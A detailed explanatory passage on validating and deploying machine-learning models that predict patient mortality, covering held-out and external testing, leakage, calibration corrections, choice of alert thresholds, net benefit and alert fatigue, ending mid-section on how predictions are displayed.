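The simplest test is to keep some patients out of training and measure the model's performance on them. *Predictive modeling of US healthcare spending in late life* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2018) set aside a third of its Medicare patients before building a model of one-year mortality. This test detects overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its training data and can perform much better on those data than on new patients. In *Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Manz and colleagues, 2019), a random forest for cancer patients at the University of Pennsylvania had an AUC of 0.98 on the patients used to build it and 0.88 on the held-out ones. The 26,525 patients had made 62,377 visits, so the researchers split the data by patient, not by visit. Otherwise the same person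 could have appeared in both groups and made the test too easy.

Held-out patients come from the same place and the same months as the training data. Testing on a later period shows whether the model stays accurate despite changes in treatment, coding and the mix of patients. *Development and Temporal External Validation of a Parsimonious, Interpretable Machine Learning Model* describes a six-month mortality model built from 23,901 admissions to care homes in Taiwan between 2020 and 2023 and tested on 6,216 admissions in 2024.

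A model may predict less well at another institution, where the patients, coding habits and ways of finding out about deaths differ. *Multicenter validation and updating of the ELDER-ICU model for severity assessment* (2026) tested a model for older intensive-care patients at hospitals in several countries. Retraining it on local data raised the AUC by 0.066 in South Korea and 0.076 in China, so the original model had missed something about the patients there. Recalibration, which adjusts the predicted percentages without rebuilding the model, improved calibration across the centres. Most models never undergo this kind of testing. Mosfeldt, Jørgensen and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of machine learning models for estimation of mortality*, note that researchers have published many models of death after hip fracture but validated few of them externally.

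In silent running, a hospital connects the model to its live records, stores the predictions without showing them to clinicians, and later compares them with which patients died. This catches practical faults that don't show up in a cleaned-up historical file, such as test results that arrive late or variables that the live system can't supply. Because clinicians can't change a patient's care in response to the hidden predictions, the deaths remain a fair test. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality*, a study of surgical patients, gives an idea of how much performance can drop when a model goes live. The version that ran on live data used 32 variables and had an AUC of 0.874, compared with 0.925 for a version with 58.

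### Information from the future and unrecorded deaths

Historical files can contain information that nobody had on the index date, a problem called leakage. For example, a blood test may carry the date of the sample although the result came back two days later. A model that uses the result on the first date then has information no doctor had. Nagarathnam and colleagues guarded against this in Epic's Curiosity model by recording the sample and the result as separate events, each with its own time, and by cutting off each patient's chart at the moment of prediction. Testing on a held-out sample won't reveal leakage, because the training data contain the same misplaced information, but running the model silently on current patients will, because the later results don't exist yet.

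Information from before the index date can cause a related problem. Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran (2025), in *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model*, studied 1,399 Stanford outpatients with metastatic cancer (cancer that has spread). They listed the five variables that most worsened each patient's predicted survival in Stanford's own model. For 406 patients, one of the five was a billing code for advance care planning, and for 80, one was a code for a palliative care visit. Using these codes was legitimate, but they show that a clinician had already recognised how ill the patient was, so part of the model's accuracy comes from identifying patients whom clinicians had already identified.

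Unrecorded deaths distort results because they are counted as survivals. Suppose a model flags 100 people and 50 of them die, but the hospital records only 40 of those deaths. The positive predictive value will appear to be 40%, and a well-calibrated model will seem to overestimate risk. If the training data are missing deaths in the same way, the model will learn risks that are too low, and a test on similar data will make those risks look correct.

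Researchers therefore add death records from outside the hospital. Parikh and colleagues used the Social Security Administration's death file, which draws on reports from relatives, funeral directors, banks and postal authorities. *Validation of an all-source composite mortality endpoint in the US population* combined medical records, obituaries, government data and claims, and checked the result against the National Death Index, the usual standard for US research.

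Some patients stop coming, and in the Stanford study 116 people had less than a year of follow-up and no recorded death. Leaving them out gives a one-year death rate of 23%, which is probably too high, because it drops people who were alive when last seen but keeps everyone known to have died. Counting them as alive gives 21%, which is probably too low. A survival estimate that uses each person's follow-up for as long as it lasted gives 22%.

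### Why a high AUC can go with a low risk

Even a model that passes all these tests may predict a high risk for only a few people. For example, if 50 of 1,000 people will die within a year, a warning sign might be present in 40 of those 50 and in 76 of the 950 who will live. The sign is ten times as common among people who die, and a model based on it alone has an AUC of 0.86, which is excellent by the usual rule of thumb. But only 40 of the 116 people with the sign die, so the highest risk the model predicts for anyone is 34%.

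The AUC compares one person who died with one who survived, as if there were equal numbers of each. In this population there are 19 survivors for every death, so even if only a small percentage of survivors have the sign, they can outnumber the people who die. If half of the 1,000 were going to die and the sign were just as informative, the AUC would still be 0.86, but people with the sign would have a 91% risk of dying.

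### Correcting scores from balanced training

Makar and colleagues trained their random forest on balanced data, which creates an artificial population where deaths are overrepresented. Only 4.7% of their tumour group died within six months, so a score of 0.70 in that group does not mean a 70% risk.

The correction uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In a balanced sample the odds of death are 1 before the model looks at anything about the patient. In the real population they are much lower, so the score's odds have to be multiplied by the true death rate's odds:

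corrected odds = score ÷ (1 − score) × death rate ÷ (1 − death rate)

corrected risk = corrected odds ÷ (1 + corrected odds)

A score of 0.70 corresponds to odds of 0.70 ÷ 0.30, or 2.33. The death rate of 4.7% corresponds to odds of 0.047 ÷ 0.953, or 0.049. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.115, which convert to a risk of 0.115 ÷ 1.115, or about 10%.

| Score from balanced training | Corrected risk at a 4.7% death rate |
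|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2% |
| 0.50 | 5% |
| 0.70 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 31% |
| 0.95 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 83% |

Correcting the scores doesn't change the ranking of patients or the AUC, because a higher score always gives a higher corrected risk. It does change the percentages a great deal. A clinic that read the uncorrected scores as risks would tell many patients with a 10% risk that they would probably die within six months.

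The formula is only approximate for a random forest, because it assumes that the score is a true probability within the balanced sample, while a forest's score is the share of trees that predict death. Einav and colleagues also trained on equal numbers of deaths and survivors, and derived the same correction in a different algebraic form. They suspected that it might not hold exactly in real data, so they compared scores with observed death rates in a separate group of patients with the natural death rate, and fitted a curve to convert scores into death rates. When they sorted the test patients into 20 groups by predicted risk, the predicted and observed death rates agreed well.

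### How predictable death is in Medicare

About a quarter of Medicare spending goes to people in their last year of life. Commentators often call this wasteful because they take it to mean that doctors spend heavily on patients who are certain to die. Einav and colleagues wanted to test this argument, which holds only if someone could have known in advance who those patients were.

The study covered about 5.6 million people in traditional Medicare who were alive on 1 January 2008. The researchers used the previous year's claims to measure diagnoses, visits, hospital stays and spending, and how these had changed during the year. They combined a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a lasso into one prediction of death within 12 months, which had an AUC of 0.867 when tested on 1.88 million held-out people.

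For 95% of people, the predicted risk of dying during the year was below about 25%. Fewer than 10% of those who died had started the year with a predicted risk above 50%. Even among the 1% of people with the highest predicted risk (above 46%), 45% survived the year.

These high-risk patients also accounted for little of the spending. The riskiest 1% of people, including survivors, accounted for less than 5%, while the 5% of people who died accounted for 21% counting back 12 months from each death, or 15% counting forward from 1 January. Medicare spends more on sicker people, whether they recover or die, and this alone explained 30% to 50% of the concentration of spending on those who died. The study shows that patients who were nearly certain to die made up too small a share of deaths to explain the cost of the last year of life, but it doesn't rule out futile treatment in individual cases.

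A better model might have changed the result, so Einav and colleagues built an artificial one using the actual deaths. They took 90% of each person's predicted risk and added ten percentage points if the person had died. A 3% risk became 12.7% for someone who died and 2.7% for someone who lived. Three quarters of people had started below 5%, so the extra ten points lifted most of those who died above most of the survivors, and the AUC rose to 0.963. But a 12.7% risk is still low, and the cutoff for the riskiest 1% rose only from about 46% to about 47%. That group still accounted for only about 5% of spending.

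The exercise is weakened because the artificial risks are not calibrated. Nobody who died could score below 10%, so everyone below 10% survived, and people above 10% must have died more often than their scores indicate. Recalibration would have raised the scores above 10%. The artificial predictor shows that a model can have an outstanding AUC without giving many people a high risk, but it probably understates what a real model with that AUC could do. The researchers accept that near-perfect prediction would change their conclusion.

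### Starting from sicker patients

Death was more predictable when Einav and colleagues looked only at people who were already very ill, or made the prediction on the day someone entered hospital.

| Group and date of prediction | Died within a year | 95th percentile of predicted risk | People who died whose risk had been above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, 1 January | 5% | 24% | 9% |
| Metastatic cancer, 1 January | 34% | 68% | 32% |
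| Everyone admitted, day of admission | 21% | 67% | 40% |
| Admitted with metastatic cancer, day of admission | 63% | 81% | 82% |

The model for hospital admissions had a slightly lower AUC than the model for everyone (0.844 against 0.867), but it predicted a high risk for far more people because far more of them died. Even among people who died within a year of being admitted with metastatic cancer, only 12% had a predicted risk above 80%. That figure may be too low. The 99th percentile of predicted risk was between 79% and 81% in every group of admitted patients, which suggests that the curve used to correct the scores levelled off there.

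Patients admitted with metastatic cancer accounted for only 7% of Medicare deaths in a year, so a model can predict well in this group and still miss most of the people who will die.

The results also depend on the date of prediction. Someone who died in November 2008 might have been fairly well in January and received a cancer diagnosis in August. No model could have predicted that from the 2007 claims, but one that ran again in September might have assigned a high risk. The University of Pennsylvania generated new predictions for its cancer patients every Thursday, according to *Trajectories of mortality risk among patients with cancer and associated end-of-life utilization*. Repeating the prediction gives the model more chances to identify a patient, but a late flag leaves less time to act.

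### Whether richer records and newer models have changed this

Einav and colleagues argued in 2018 that medical records would add little to detailed insurance claims. Later models such as Curiosity have higher AUCs in some settings, but partly because the patients were easier to rank by risk. Nagarathnam and colleagues caution that their results do not show that the simulated risks are calibrated for individual patients.

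The death rate among the highest-risk patients is a more useful comparison. In the Cigna model, which used prescriptions and laboratory claims, 44% of the riskiest 1% died within a year. In the 2008 Medicare data, 55% did. Cigna's members had a somewhat lower death rate overall, so the lower figure does not mean that prediction got worse. It does suggest that the conclusion still holds for a whole insured population, and that about half of even the riskiest people will survive the year. A person's six-month risk can't be higher than their one-year risk, so predictions for the period that matters to hospice will be lower still.

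Models for narrower groups can be much more decisive. Elfiky, Pany and colleagues (2018), in *Development and Application of a Machine Learning Approach to Assess Short-term Mortality*, used medical records to predict death among 26,946 cancer patients starting chemotherapy. Their model's AUC for death within 180 days was 0.870, almost the same as for Einav and colleagues' Medicare population. But 74.8% of the tenth of patients it ranked as riskiest died within that time, compared with 0.2% of the tenth it ranked as least risky. The model still worked for experimental treatments introduced after the years it was trained on.

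Such models may also outperform specialists. *Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model* (Zachariah, Rossi and colleagues, 2022) found that a model predicted three-month mortality better than 74 oncologists did for 2,041 patients with metastatic solid tumours. The advantage was clear for breast and gastrointestinal cancers. For lung, genitourinary and rare cancers, the difference could have been due to chance.

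### The University of Pennsylvania's cancer algorithm

Pennsylvania's six-month algorithm has been through more of these checks than most. Parikh and colleagues built it from the records of adults who visited one of 11 cancer clinics between February and July 2016, whether or not they were having treatment. Of these patients, 4.0% died within 180 days. The 559 variables included counts of diagnoses over the patient's whole history and over the previous 180 days, and laboratory results from those 180 days. The latest levels of two substances in the blood were among the most informative variables: albumin, a protein that often falls in serious illness, and alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that can rise when cancer reaches the liver or bones.

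The researchers compared three methods on the held-out 30% of patients. The AUC was 0.88 for a random forest, 0.87 for gradient-boosted trees and 0.86 for logistic regression, differences small enough to be due to chance. Calibration differed more. The riskiest 2% of patients had predicted risks above 27% with the random forest but above only 15% with the gradient-boosted trees, although about half of the patients in each group died. The gradient-boosted model underestimated risk across the whole range, and the researchers did not recalibrate it in that study.

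For four weeks in October 2018, 15 clinicians at a community practice received weekly lists of patients whose predicted risk was 30% or more, according to an earlier version of the gradient-boosted model. They assessed 171 of the 328 cases and judged 100 suitable for a conversation about goals and end-of-life wishes in the coming week. The average predicted risk was 67% for patients they judged suitable and 64% for the rest, so predicted risk did little to distinguish the two groups.

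Clinicians might have answered "no" because the conversation had already taken place or that week was a bad time for it, rather than because they expected the patient to live. The lists also left out everyone below 30%, so the survey can't show how many suitable patients the model missed.

Manz, Chivers and colleagues tested the gradient-boosted algorithm prospectively in March and April 2019, running it silently before oncology visits. Their paper, *Prospective validation of a machine learning algorithm to predict short-term mortality*, covers 25,537 patients at the main hospital and 12 community practices. The AUC was 0.89, slightly higher than on the 2016 data, and ranged from 0.82 for cancers of the chest to 0.96 for breast cancer. At a 40% risk threshold, 44.5% of flagged patients died within 180 days, compared with 3.0% of the others. The predicted risks matched the observed death rates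 well up to 40% and a little less well above that.

The published version of the study covered 24,582 patients and gave nearly the same results, according to Physician's Weekly. The algorithm flagged 2.5% of patients, and 45.2% of those flagged died. It flagged only a little over a quarter of all the patients who died. It still predicted death better than two common alternatives, based on a doctor's rating of the patient's physical function and on a list of the patient's other illnesses.

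These results show that the algorithm kept working three years later and on live records. But every patient came from the health system that built it, so the results don't show how it would perform elsewhere.

### Recent tests at other institutions

Some prognostic tools remain accurate outside the country where they were developed. The Walter Index, developed in the United States, estimates the risk that an older hospital patient will die within 12 months. Avelino-Silva, Lee and colleagues applied it to 2,780 patients aged 70 or over in Brazil and found it about as accurate there as in the original US group (*External Validation of the Walter Index for Posthospitalization Mortality Prediction*, 2025).

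Epic's End of Life Care Index performed worse at Stanford than Epic had reported. The index is a logistic regression model, designed for all adults, that scores each patient's risk of dying within a year from 0 to 100. Epic reported an AUC of 0.86 for cancer patients. Gensheimer and colleagues, who had noticed that some of their own patients' scores looked wrong, found an AUC of 0.73 in people with metastatic cancer. The AUC for death within 180 days was 0.74.

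Epic's figure could still be right despite the drop. Epic's cancer group, like Makar and colleagues' tumour group, presumably mixed early and advanced cancers, whereas everyone in the Stanford study had cancer that had spread, and the index does not use cancer stage. Better prediction was possible in the Stanford group. Stanford's own model, built for patients with metastatic cancer, had an AUC of 0.82 for one year and 0.85 for 180 days in the same people, though it had the advantage of being trained at the same institution.

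The positive predictive value was higher at Stanford, although the AUC was lower. Epic had set its high-risk cut-off so that 25% of high-risk patients in a general population would die within a year. At Stanford, 38% of high-risk patients died within a year, because 23% of the whole group died, compared with about 1.5% of the patients Epic used to develop the index. Epic states that the score is not a calibrated probability, so a score of 45 does not mean a 45% risk.

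The study gives a positive predictive value of 65% for the Stanford model when it flags the same number of patients, 484. That can't be right, because 65% of 484 is about 315 and only 297 patients died within the year. The 75% sensitivity in the same table implies a positive predictive value of about 46%. When the researchers counted patients lost to follow-up as alive, the positive predictive value was 40%.

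## Choosing whom to flag: false alarms and missed deaths

The University of Pennsylvania has used its cancer algorithm with three thresholds. In the 2018 survey, clinicians were shown patients with a predicted risk of 30% or more. Parikh and colleagues based that threshold on the clinicians' consensus and on earlier work with hospital palliative care. The silent test in 2019 used 40%. A later trial, in which flags prompted clinicians to talk with patients about their goals, used 10%.

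A lower threshold misses fewer deaths but causes more false alarms. The right threshold for the algorithm depends on what happens to patients after they are flagged.

### An illustrative case

Two published figures allow a rough estimate of the trade-off. In the tumour group that Makar and colleagues tested, 4.4% of people died within six months and the random forest had an AUC of 0.826. Among 10,000 such people, 440 would die and 9,560 would survive.

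The AUC doesn't show how many people in each group score above a given threshold, so the estimate also needs an assumption about how the scores are distributed. A common assumption is that the scores in each group follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, with the same spread but a higher average among people who die. Suppose the clinic is willing to flag 5% of survivors by mistake.

1. Under this assumption, AUC = Φ(d ÷ √2). Here d is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x. Φ(0.9385) is 0.826, so d = 0.9385 × 1.4142 = 1.327.
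2. The top 5% of a normal curve starts 1.645 standard deviations above its average, so the threshold goes there on the survivors' curve. This gives 0.05 × 9,560 = 478 false alarms.
3. On the curve for people who die, the same threshold is only 1.645 − 1.327 = 0.318 standard deviations above the average. About 37.5% of that curve lies higher, so the model flags 0.375 × 440 = 165 deaths.
4. The other 275 are missed deaths.

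The model misses five in eight deaths, and 74% of the 643 people it flags survive, even though its AUC of 0.826 is excellent by the usual rule of thumb.

The same steps give the results for other thresholds. The second column shows the predicted risk at each threshold if the model is well calibrated.

| Survivors flagged by mistake | Threshold | Deaths flagged | Missed deaths | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
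|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29% | 70 | 370 | 96 | 42% |
| 5% | 14% | 165 | 275 | 478 | 26% |
| 10% | 9% | 228 | 212 | 956 | 19% |
| 20% | 6% | 302 | 138 | 1,912 | 14% |

As the threshold falls, each additional death identified brings more false alarms. Lowering it from 14% to 9% identifies 63 more deaths but adds 478 false alarms, or about eight per death. Lowering it from 9% to 6% adds about 13 per death. These numbers are only a guide, because real scores don't follow such tidy curves, especially in a group that mixes small, treated cancers with advanced ones.

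### Counts from the Pennsylvania trial

*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports counts for 20,506 cancer patients at a threshold of 10%.

| | Died | Alive at end of follow-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 795 | 1,466 | 2,261 |
| Not flagged | 622 | 17,623 | 18,245 |
| Total | 1,417 | 19,089 | 20,506 |

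Of the 2,261 patients flagged, 795 died, a positive predictive value of 35%, and the other 1,466 were false alarms. There were 1,417 deaths in total, so sensitivity was 56% and 622 deaths were missed.

The trial counted deaths until the end of follow-up rather than at six months, and patients entered it at different times over about ten months. A patient who died eight months after being flagged could count as a correct prediction, and one who entered late and died after follow-up ended would count as a survivor. The figures therefore measure the flags' accuracy over this trial's follow-up, not the algorithm's accuracy at six months.

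At the 40% threshold in the earlier silent test, the algorithm flagged a little over a quarter of the patients who died, with a positive predictive value of about 45%. The lower threshold seems to have identified about twice that share with a modest drop in positive predictive value, though the comparison is rough because the patients and the follow-up differed.

Many false alarms are also only partly wrong, because the patient dies within a year of the six-month cutoff. When Parikh and colleagues flagged the riskiest 2% of patients in the 2016 data, 51.3% of them died within 180 days and 64.4% within 500 days. So about a quarter of the false alarms at six months had died by day 500.

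A more accurate predictor can raise fewer false alarms without missing more deaths. Zachariah and colleagues set their model's threshold so that it found 30% of three-month deaths, the same share as the oncologists found. Of the patients the model flagged, 60.0% died within three months, compared with 34.8% of those the oncologists picked. Flagging only the patients that both picked raised the figure to 68.6%, but found just 12.5% of the deaths.

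### When a flag is worth acting on

A simple rule connects the threshold to the consequences of acting. Let B be the benefit of acting on someone who would die within the period, and H the harm of acting on someone who would survive, each compared with doing nothing. If a patient's risk is p, acting brings the benefit with probability p and the harm with probability 1 − p. It is worthwhile on average when

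p × B > (1 − p) × H

which rearranges to

p > H ÷ (H + B)

If the benefit is nine times the harm, then H = 1 and B = 9, and the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. The threshold is 50% if benefit and harm are equal, and 80% if the harm is four times the benefit.

The rule applies to a patient whose predicted risk is exactly at the threshold. At a 10% threshold, nine such patients survive for each one who dies. Most flagged patients are at higher risk than that, which is why 35% of them could die in the Pennsylvania trial. The rule also requires a well-calibrated model, because a model that overstates risk will flag people for whom acting does more harm than good.

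The same 9-to-1 judgement can be used to score the trial's flags. Each false alarm cancels one ninth of a correct flag, so the flags were worth 795 − 1,466 ÷ 9, or about 632 correct flags with no false alarms. Flagging everyone would have scored 1,417 − 19,089 ÷ 9, or about −704, which is worse than flagging nobody. Some clinicians may think these conversations do so much good, and so little harm, that every cancer patient should have one. Extending them to the unflagged patients would be justified only if the benefit of a correct flag were more than 28 times the harm of a false alarm, because 17,623 of those patients survived and 622 died.

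Researchers usually divide this score by the number of patients and call the result net benefit. The net benefit of the Pennsylvania flags is 0.031. *An Updated Mortality and Community Discharge Prognostic Model for Older Adults* reports a net benefit of 0.02 to 0.04 for a nursing facility that arranges care conferences or palliative care referrals at a threshold between 30% and 50%. That equals two to four correct flags per 100 residents with no false alarms.

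### Putting numbers on harm and benefit

The rule's threshold is only as reliable as the values used for H and B. Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, measured both in money. They studied advance care planning, in which clinicians record a patient's values and wishes for future care, among people admitted to Stanford Hospital. They estimated that planning would lower six-month healthcare costs from $37,085 to $28,613 for a patient who needed it, a benefit (B) of $8,472. For a patient who did not need it, they estimated that planning would raise costs from $11,646 to $14,970, a harm (H) of $3,324. These values give a threshold of 28%.

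In that calculation, 28% is the chance that planning is appropriate, not the chance of death. A palliative care nurse judged appropriateness using the surprise question. The savings figures came from a trial of hospital palliative care consultations in 2002 and 2003. Jung and colleagues used spending because the figures were available, but they accept that hospital bills don't show whether care matches the patient's wishes, which is the real purpose. Savings also leave out most of what a patient would value. *Cost-Aware Prediction (CAP)* (2025), which describes a tool for heart failure, lists harm to quality of life separately from healthcare costs at each threshold.

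In *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, Taseen and Ethier (2021) instead inferred the values from what doctors did. At two hospitals in Sherbrooke, Quebec, doctors had recorded patients' wishes about resuscitation in 2,599 hospital stays that fell within the patient's last year of life and 5,049 that did not. Taseen and Ethier took this ratio to mean that doctors considered a missed patient 1.9 times as harmful as an unnecessary discussion, which implies a threshold of about 34%.

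That threshold is probably too high. The ratio is an average over all the patients whose wishes doctors recorded, but the threshold should be the risk of the least ill patient whom they thought it worth asking. In the Pennsylvania trial, almost the same share of flagged patients died (35%), although the threshold was 10%.

### How the harms differ by action

A conversation about care goals takes a clinician's time and may frighten a patient who had not expected to die soon. It does not require any change in treatment, however, and Manz and colleagues consider such conversations appropriate at any stage of cancer. If the model misses a death, the patient can spend the last weeks on chemotherapy or in intensive care without having had a chance to refuse. A low threshold such as 10% is therefore reasonable. The Quebec data offer some support for it. Among patients whose wishes doctors had recorded,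 most did not want cardiopulmonary resuscitation when their predicted one-year risk exceeded 10% to 15%. But doctors had chosen whom to ask, so the preference may be less common among the others.

Palliative care specialists are often in short supply, so a referral prompted by a false alarm may delay care for someone else. *Predicting mortality in patients diagnosed with advanced dementia* illustrates the choice of whom to flag among people admitted to hospital.

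*Predicting mortality in patients diagnosed with advanced dementia* estimates that 78% of the patients referred at a threshold of 70% would die within a year, but so would 26% of those not referred. At a threshold of 30%, about half of the referred patients and 17% of the others would die within a year.

A palliative care referral may, however, help a patient whether or not death is near. *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions* (2020) argues that the effect of a consultation on quality of life probably varies widely between patients, and that nobody has established whether it rises with the risk of death. If a patient with severe pain would benefit from referral even if they survived, then H is negative for that patient, and the rule favours referral at any predicted risk.

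Stopping chemotherapy is much more dangerous to get wrong. It spares a patient who would have died soon the side effects and hospital visits, but it may take months or years of life from one who would have lived. If that loss is four times as large as the benefit, the threshold for stopping is an 80% risk of death, and many people would set it higher. Elfiky and colleagues suggest that their model could help guide decisions about starting chemotherapy, but about a quarter of the patients in its highest-risk tenth were still alive after 180 days.

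Some of those patients may have survived because of the chemotherapy, and the model can't predict how they would have fared without it. Raising the threshold doesn't solve this problem. A high predicted risk is a good reason for an oncologist to reconsider the treatment plan, but it isn't enough to justify ending treatment.

The harm of entering hospice too early varies more from one patient to another. A patient with no useful treatment left gives up little and gains nursing, equipment and support for the family, while a patient on dialysis may die within weeks of stopping it. Patients can leave hospice and resume treatment, which limits the harm of a mistake unless the disease has advanced too far by then. A hospital can reasonably set a single threshold for starting conversations but not for enrolling people in hospice, because for enrollment H and B depend on the treatment each patient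 would give up and how much they value it.

### Whether the six-month rule means 50%

Medicare requires a life expectancy of six months or less, but the risk threshold this implies depends on how life expectancy is defined. If it means median survival, a patient would need a six-month risk of death of at least 50%, because half of similar patients die within the median survival time. If it means average survival, the threshold is usually higher, because a few long survivors raise the average. For example, if the risk of death stays the same from month to month, an average survival of six months means that 63% of patients die within six months.

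Medicare's rules don't specify a probability, so 50% is a plausible reading of them and not a legal cut-off. A 50% threshold would also flag very few people. In the illustrative case, it would flag about 35 of the 10,000, including only 21 of the 440 who die. Einav and colleagues found that, across Medicare, fewer than 10% of those who died within a year had a predicted risk above 50% at the start of that year.

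A hospital that wants earlier hospice referrals therefore needs a much lower threshold for starting a conversation. Doctors can assess eligibility afterwards if the patient is interested. At a 10% threshold, a flag isn't evidence that a patient qualifies, since nearly two thirds of the flagged patients in the Pennsylvania trial were alive at the end of follow-up.

### When staff capacity sets the threshold

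In practice, the number of patients staff can see often determines the threshold. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a programme that shows clinicians the number of alerts, the sensitivity and the positive predictive value at several thresholds and lets them choose one. Another of its measures is the number needed to alert, which is the number of flags for each correct one. It was 2.8 in the Pennsylvania trial.

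Another option in the programme is Youden's index, which picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity (the share of survivors who are not flagged). Using it involves an implicit judgement about harm. In the illustrative case, it would set the threshold at 4.4%, the death rate of the whole group, and flag about 2,750 people. By the decision rule, that threshold makes sense only if the benefit of acting is about 22 times the harm.

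Taseen and Ethier chose alert thresholds based on workload. They simulated alerts for 10% of eligible hospital admissions, about six a day, which required thresholds between 42% and 48%, depending on the model. The best of their four models had a sensitivity of 37% and a positive predictive value of 63%. A threshold of 10% to 15% might have suited patients better, but it would have produced alerts for more than half of admissions.

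A correct alert can be useless if the doctor has already acted. In Sherbrooke, doctors had recorded resuscitation wishes in 69% of the hospital stays of patients who died within a year. The best model needed 5.4 alerts to reach one more patient who died within a year and had no recorded wishes, assuming that every alert led to a discussion. Its AUC was 0.85 at both hospitals, but it needed 4.4 alerts at one and 11.0 at the other, because doctors at the second already recorded wishes more often. At that second hospital, the simplest model would have produced 456 alerts in a year and found four dying patients whose wishes were not on record.

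The Stanford simulation also estimated how much benefit is lost when staff time is limited. The general medicine service admitted an average of 9.4 patients a day. With time for one planning conversation a day, staff achieved just under half the benefit possible with unlimited time, and with time for five they achieved nearly all of it. The simulation counted only correctly flagged patients towards the daily limit. On a real ward, false alarms also take up time, so the losses would probably be larger.

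Patients also went home before staff could finish planning. More than half of the stays lasted three days or less, and if planning took an average of two days, the benefit fell to about 75% of the maximum. If staff were also limited to three conversations a day and one patient in ten declined, it fell to about two thirds. An outpatient service that reached half of the patients missed in hospital brought it back to 76%. At every starting capacity, such a service added more benefit than enough extra staff for one more hospital conversation a day. These figures come from resampling the records of only 178 admissions.

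A clinic can also limit the number of names it shows, whatever the threshold. *Patient Identification for Serious Illness Conversations* reports that clinicians in the Pennsylvania trial could view a weekly list of up to six patients with the highest predicted risk, although the trial's later report describes lists of six or more. A cap protects clinicians' time, but the seventh patient in a busy week, who is left off the list, may have a higher risk than the first patient in a quiet week.

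Hospitals with too few palliative care specialists have alternatives to raising the threshold. *Exploring the Utility of the Modified Hospitalized‐Patient One‐Year Mortality Risk Score* proposes teaching oncologists and hospital doctors to manage symptoms and plan future care themselves, or using the number of flagged patients to argue for more specialist staff.

### Alert fatigue

Clinicians who receive many unhelpful alerts may start to dismiss alerts without reading them, including correct ones. Because of this effect, called alert fatigue, a false alarm about one patient can harm others. A low threshold can therefore lead to more missed conversations, even though the model misses fewer deaths. The decision rule does not account for this effect because it treats each patient separately.

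Doctors' reactions to other risk tools suggest the concern is realistic. *Risk prediction tools in multiple long-term conditions management* reports interviews with general practitioners and others about predictions for people with several chronic diseases. One GP described predictions as "just another burden" for practices without the capacity to respond.

The researcher Ravi Parikh says in Relias Media's *Tool Identifies Patients in Need of Serious Illness Conversations* that some doctors in the Pennsylvania trial doubted the algorithm because it had flagged patients they did not consider high-risk. Those doctors may sometimes have been wrong about the patient, but a flag that looks like a false alarm can damage trust as much as an actual false alarm.

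Clinicians also turn down many suggestions. *Recognising dying* reports that in a study of a hospital mortality model called Palliative Connect, patients' medical teams accepted only 57% of the palliative care consultations the model triggered. Alert fatigue may not be the reason, since a team may have known that the patient had already refused or was about to go home. Whatever the reason, a hospital that plans its staffing from the number of flags could overestimate how many patients will receive a consultation.

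### What an absent flag means

A clinician may take the absence of a flag to mean that the patient isn't dying. In the Pennsylvania trial, 3.4% of unflagged patients died, so any one of them was very likely to survive. But there were so many unflagged patients that they accounted for 44% of all deaths. Flags also don't distinguish a patient with a predicted risk of 9% from one with a risk of 1%, because neither is flagged.

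A strict threshold can make this mistake more tempting because its flags are usually right. Gensheimer and colleagues cite a study that compared Epic's End of Life Care Index with clinicians' own judgement of hospitalised cancer patients. The clinicians agreed with 88% of the index's flags (its positive predictive value), so doctors might reasonably trust it, but it flagged only 28% of the patients the clinicians were concerned about (its sensitivity). Similarly, *Applications of Machine Learning in Palliative Care* reports that the Stanford model that Avati and colleagues built found only 34% of deaths at a threshold where 90% of flagged patients died.

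In the Quebec data, doctors recorded wishes for 69% of patients in their last year of life without any alerts. If they kept doing so and also acted on every alert from the best model, the share would rise to about 80%. If they were falsely reassured by the lack of an alert and asked only the patients the model flagged, it would fall to 37%.

The Pennsylvania trial found no sign of such a fall. Clinicians had conversations at 3.0% of visits by unflagged patients during the intervention, up from 0.9% before it. But they also received weekly emails comparing their conversation rates for all patients with their colleagues' rates, and these emails may have offset any reassurance they took from a missing flag. A system that sends flags without such emails could have a different effect.

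## Showing a prediction to clinicians and patients

After a model flags a patient, the hospital has to decide who sees the result and in what form. The display can show a percentage, a risk category or only the patient's name, with or without reasons. The hospital may also require clinicians to give their own estimate before they see the model's. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from interviews and hypothetical written cases, where the answers did not affect any patient's care.

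### Who sees the prediction

The doctor in charge is the obvious person to receive the prediction, because they know the patient and whether a conversation about dying has already taken place. But they may also find the prediction hardest to accept. Krishnamurthy, Besculides and colleagues (2025), in *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)*, interviewed 19 US cancer clinicians about a tool that predicts death within six months. One social worker had often seen oncologists grow close to patients and then struggle to tell them there was no more treatment to offer, and thought a prediction might temper the oncologists' optimism.

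Other clinicians could use the information too. A nurse practitioner in the same study described a man with cancer and a very limited prognosis whose vascular surgeon wanted to amputate. An alert might have led the surgeon to call the oncologist first. But the more people who see a prediction, the more likely the patient is to hear about it by accident.

Some tools are meant for families. Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *New online calculator can help predict death and need for end-of-life care* describes RESPECT, a calculator that predicts death within six months and draws on data from more than 491,000 older people who used home care. Only 20% of Canadians get a home visit from a doctor in their last year of life, so many families who use RESPECT may have nobody to ask about prognosis or to explain its prediction.

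In *Machine learning-assisted prognosis prediction and surgical decision-making for glioblastoma*, Parsons, Buckley and colleagues (2026) asked 13 patients with glioblastoma (an aggressive brain cancer), 14 caregivers and 15 neurosurgeons about a model that predicts survival and function. Three of the neurosurgeons worried about patients receiving complex results without an expert to discuss them with, for instance through an online medical records portal.

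### Percentages, categories and lists

| What the clinician sees | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
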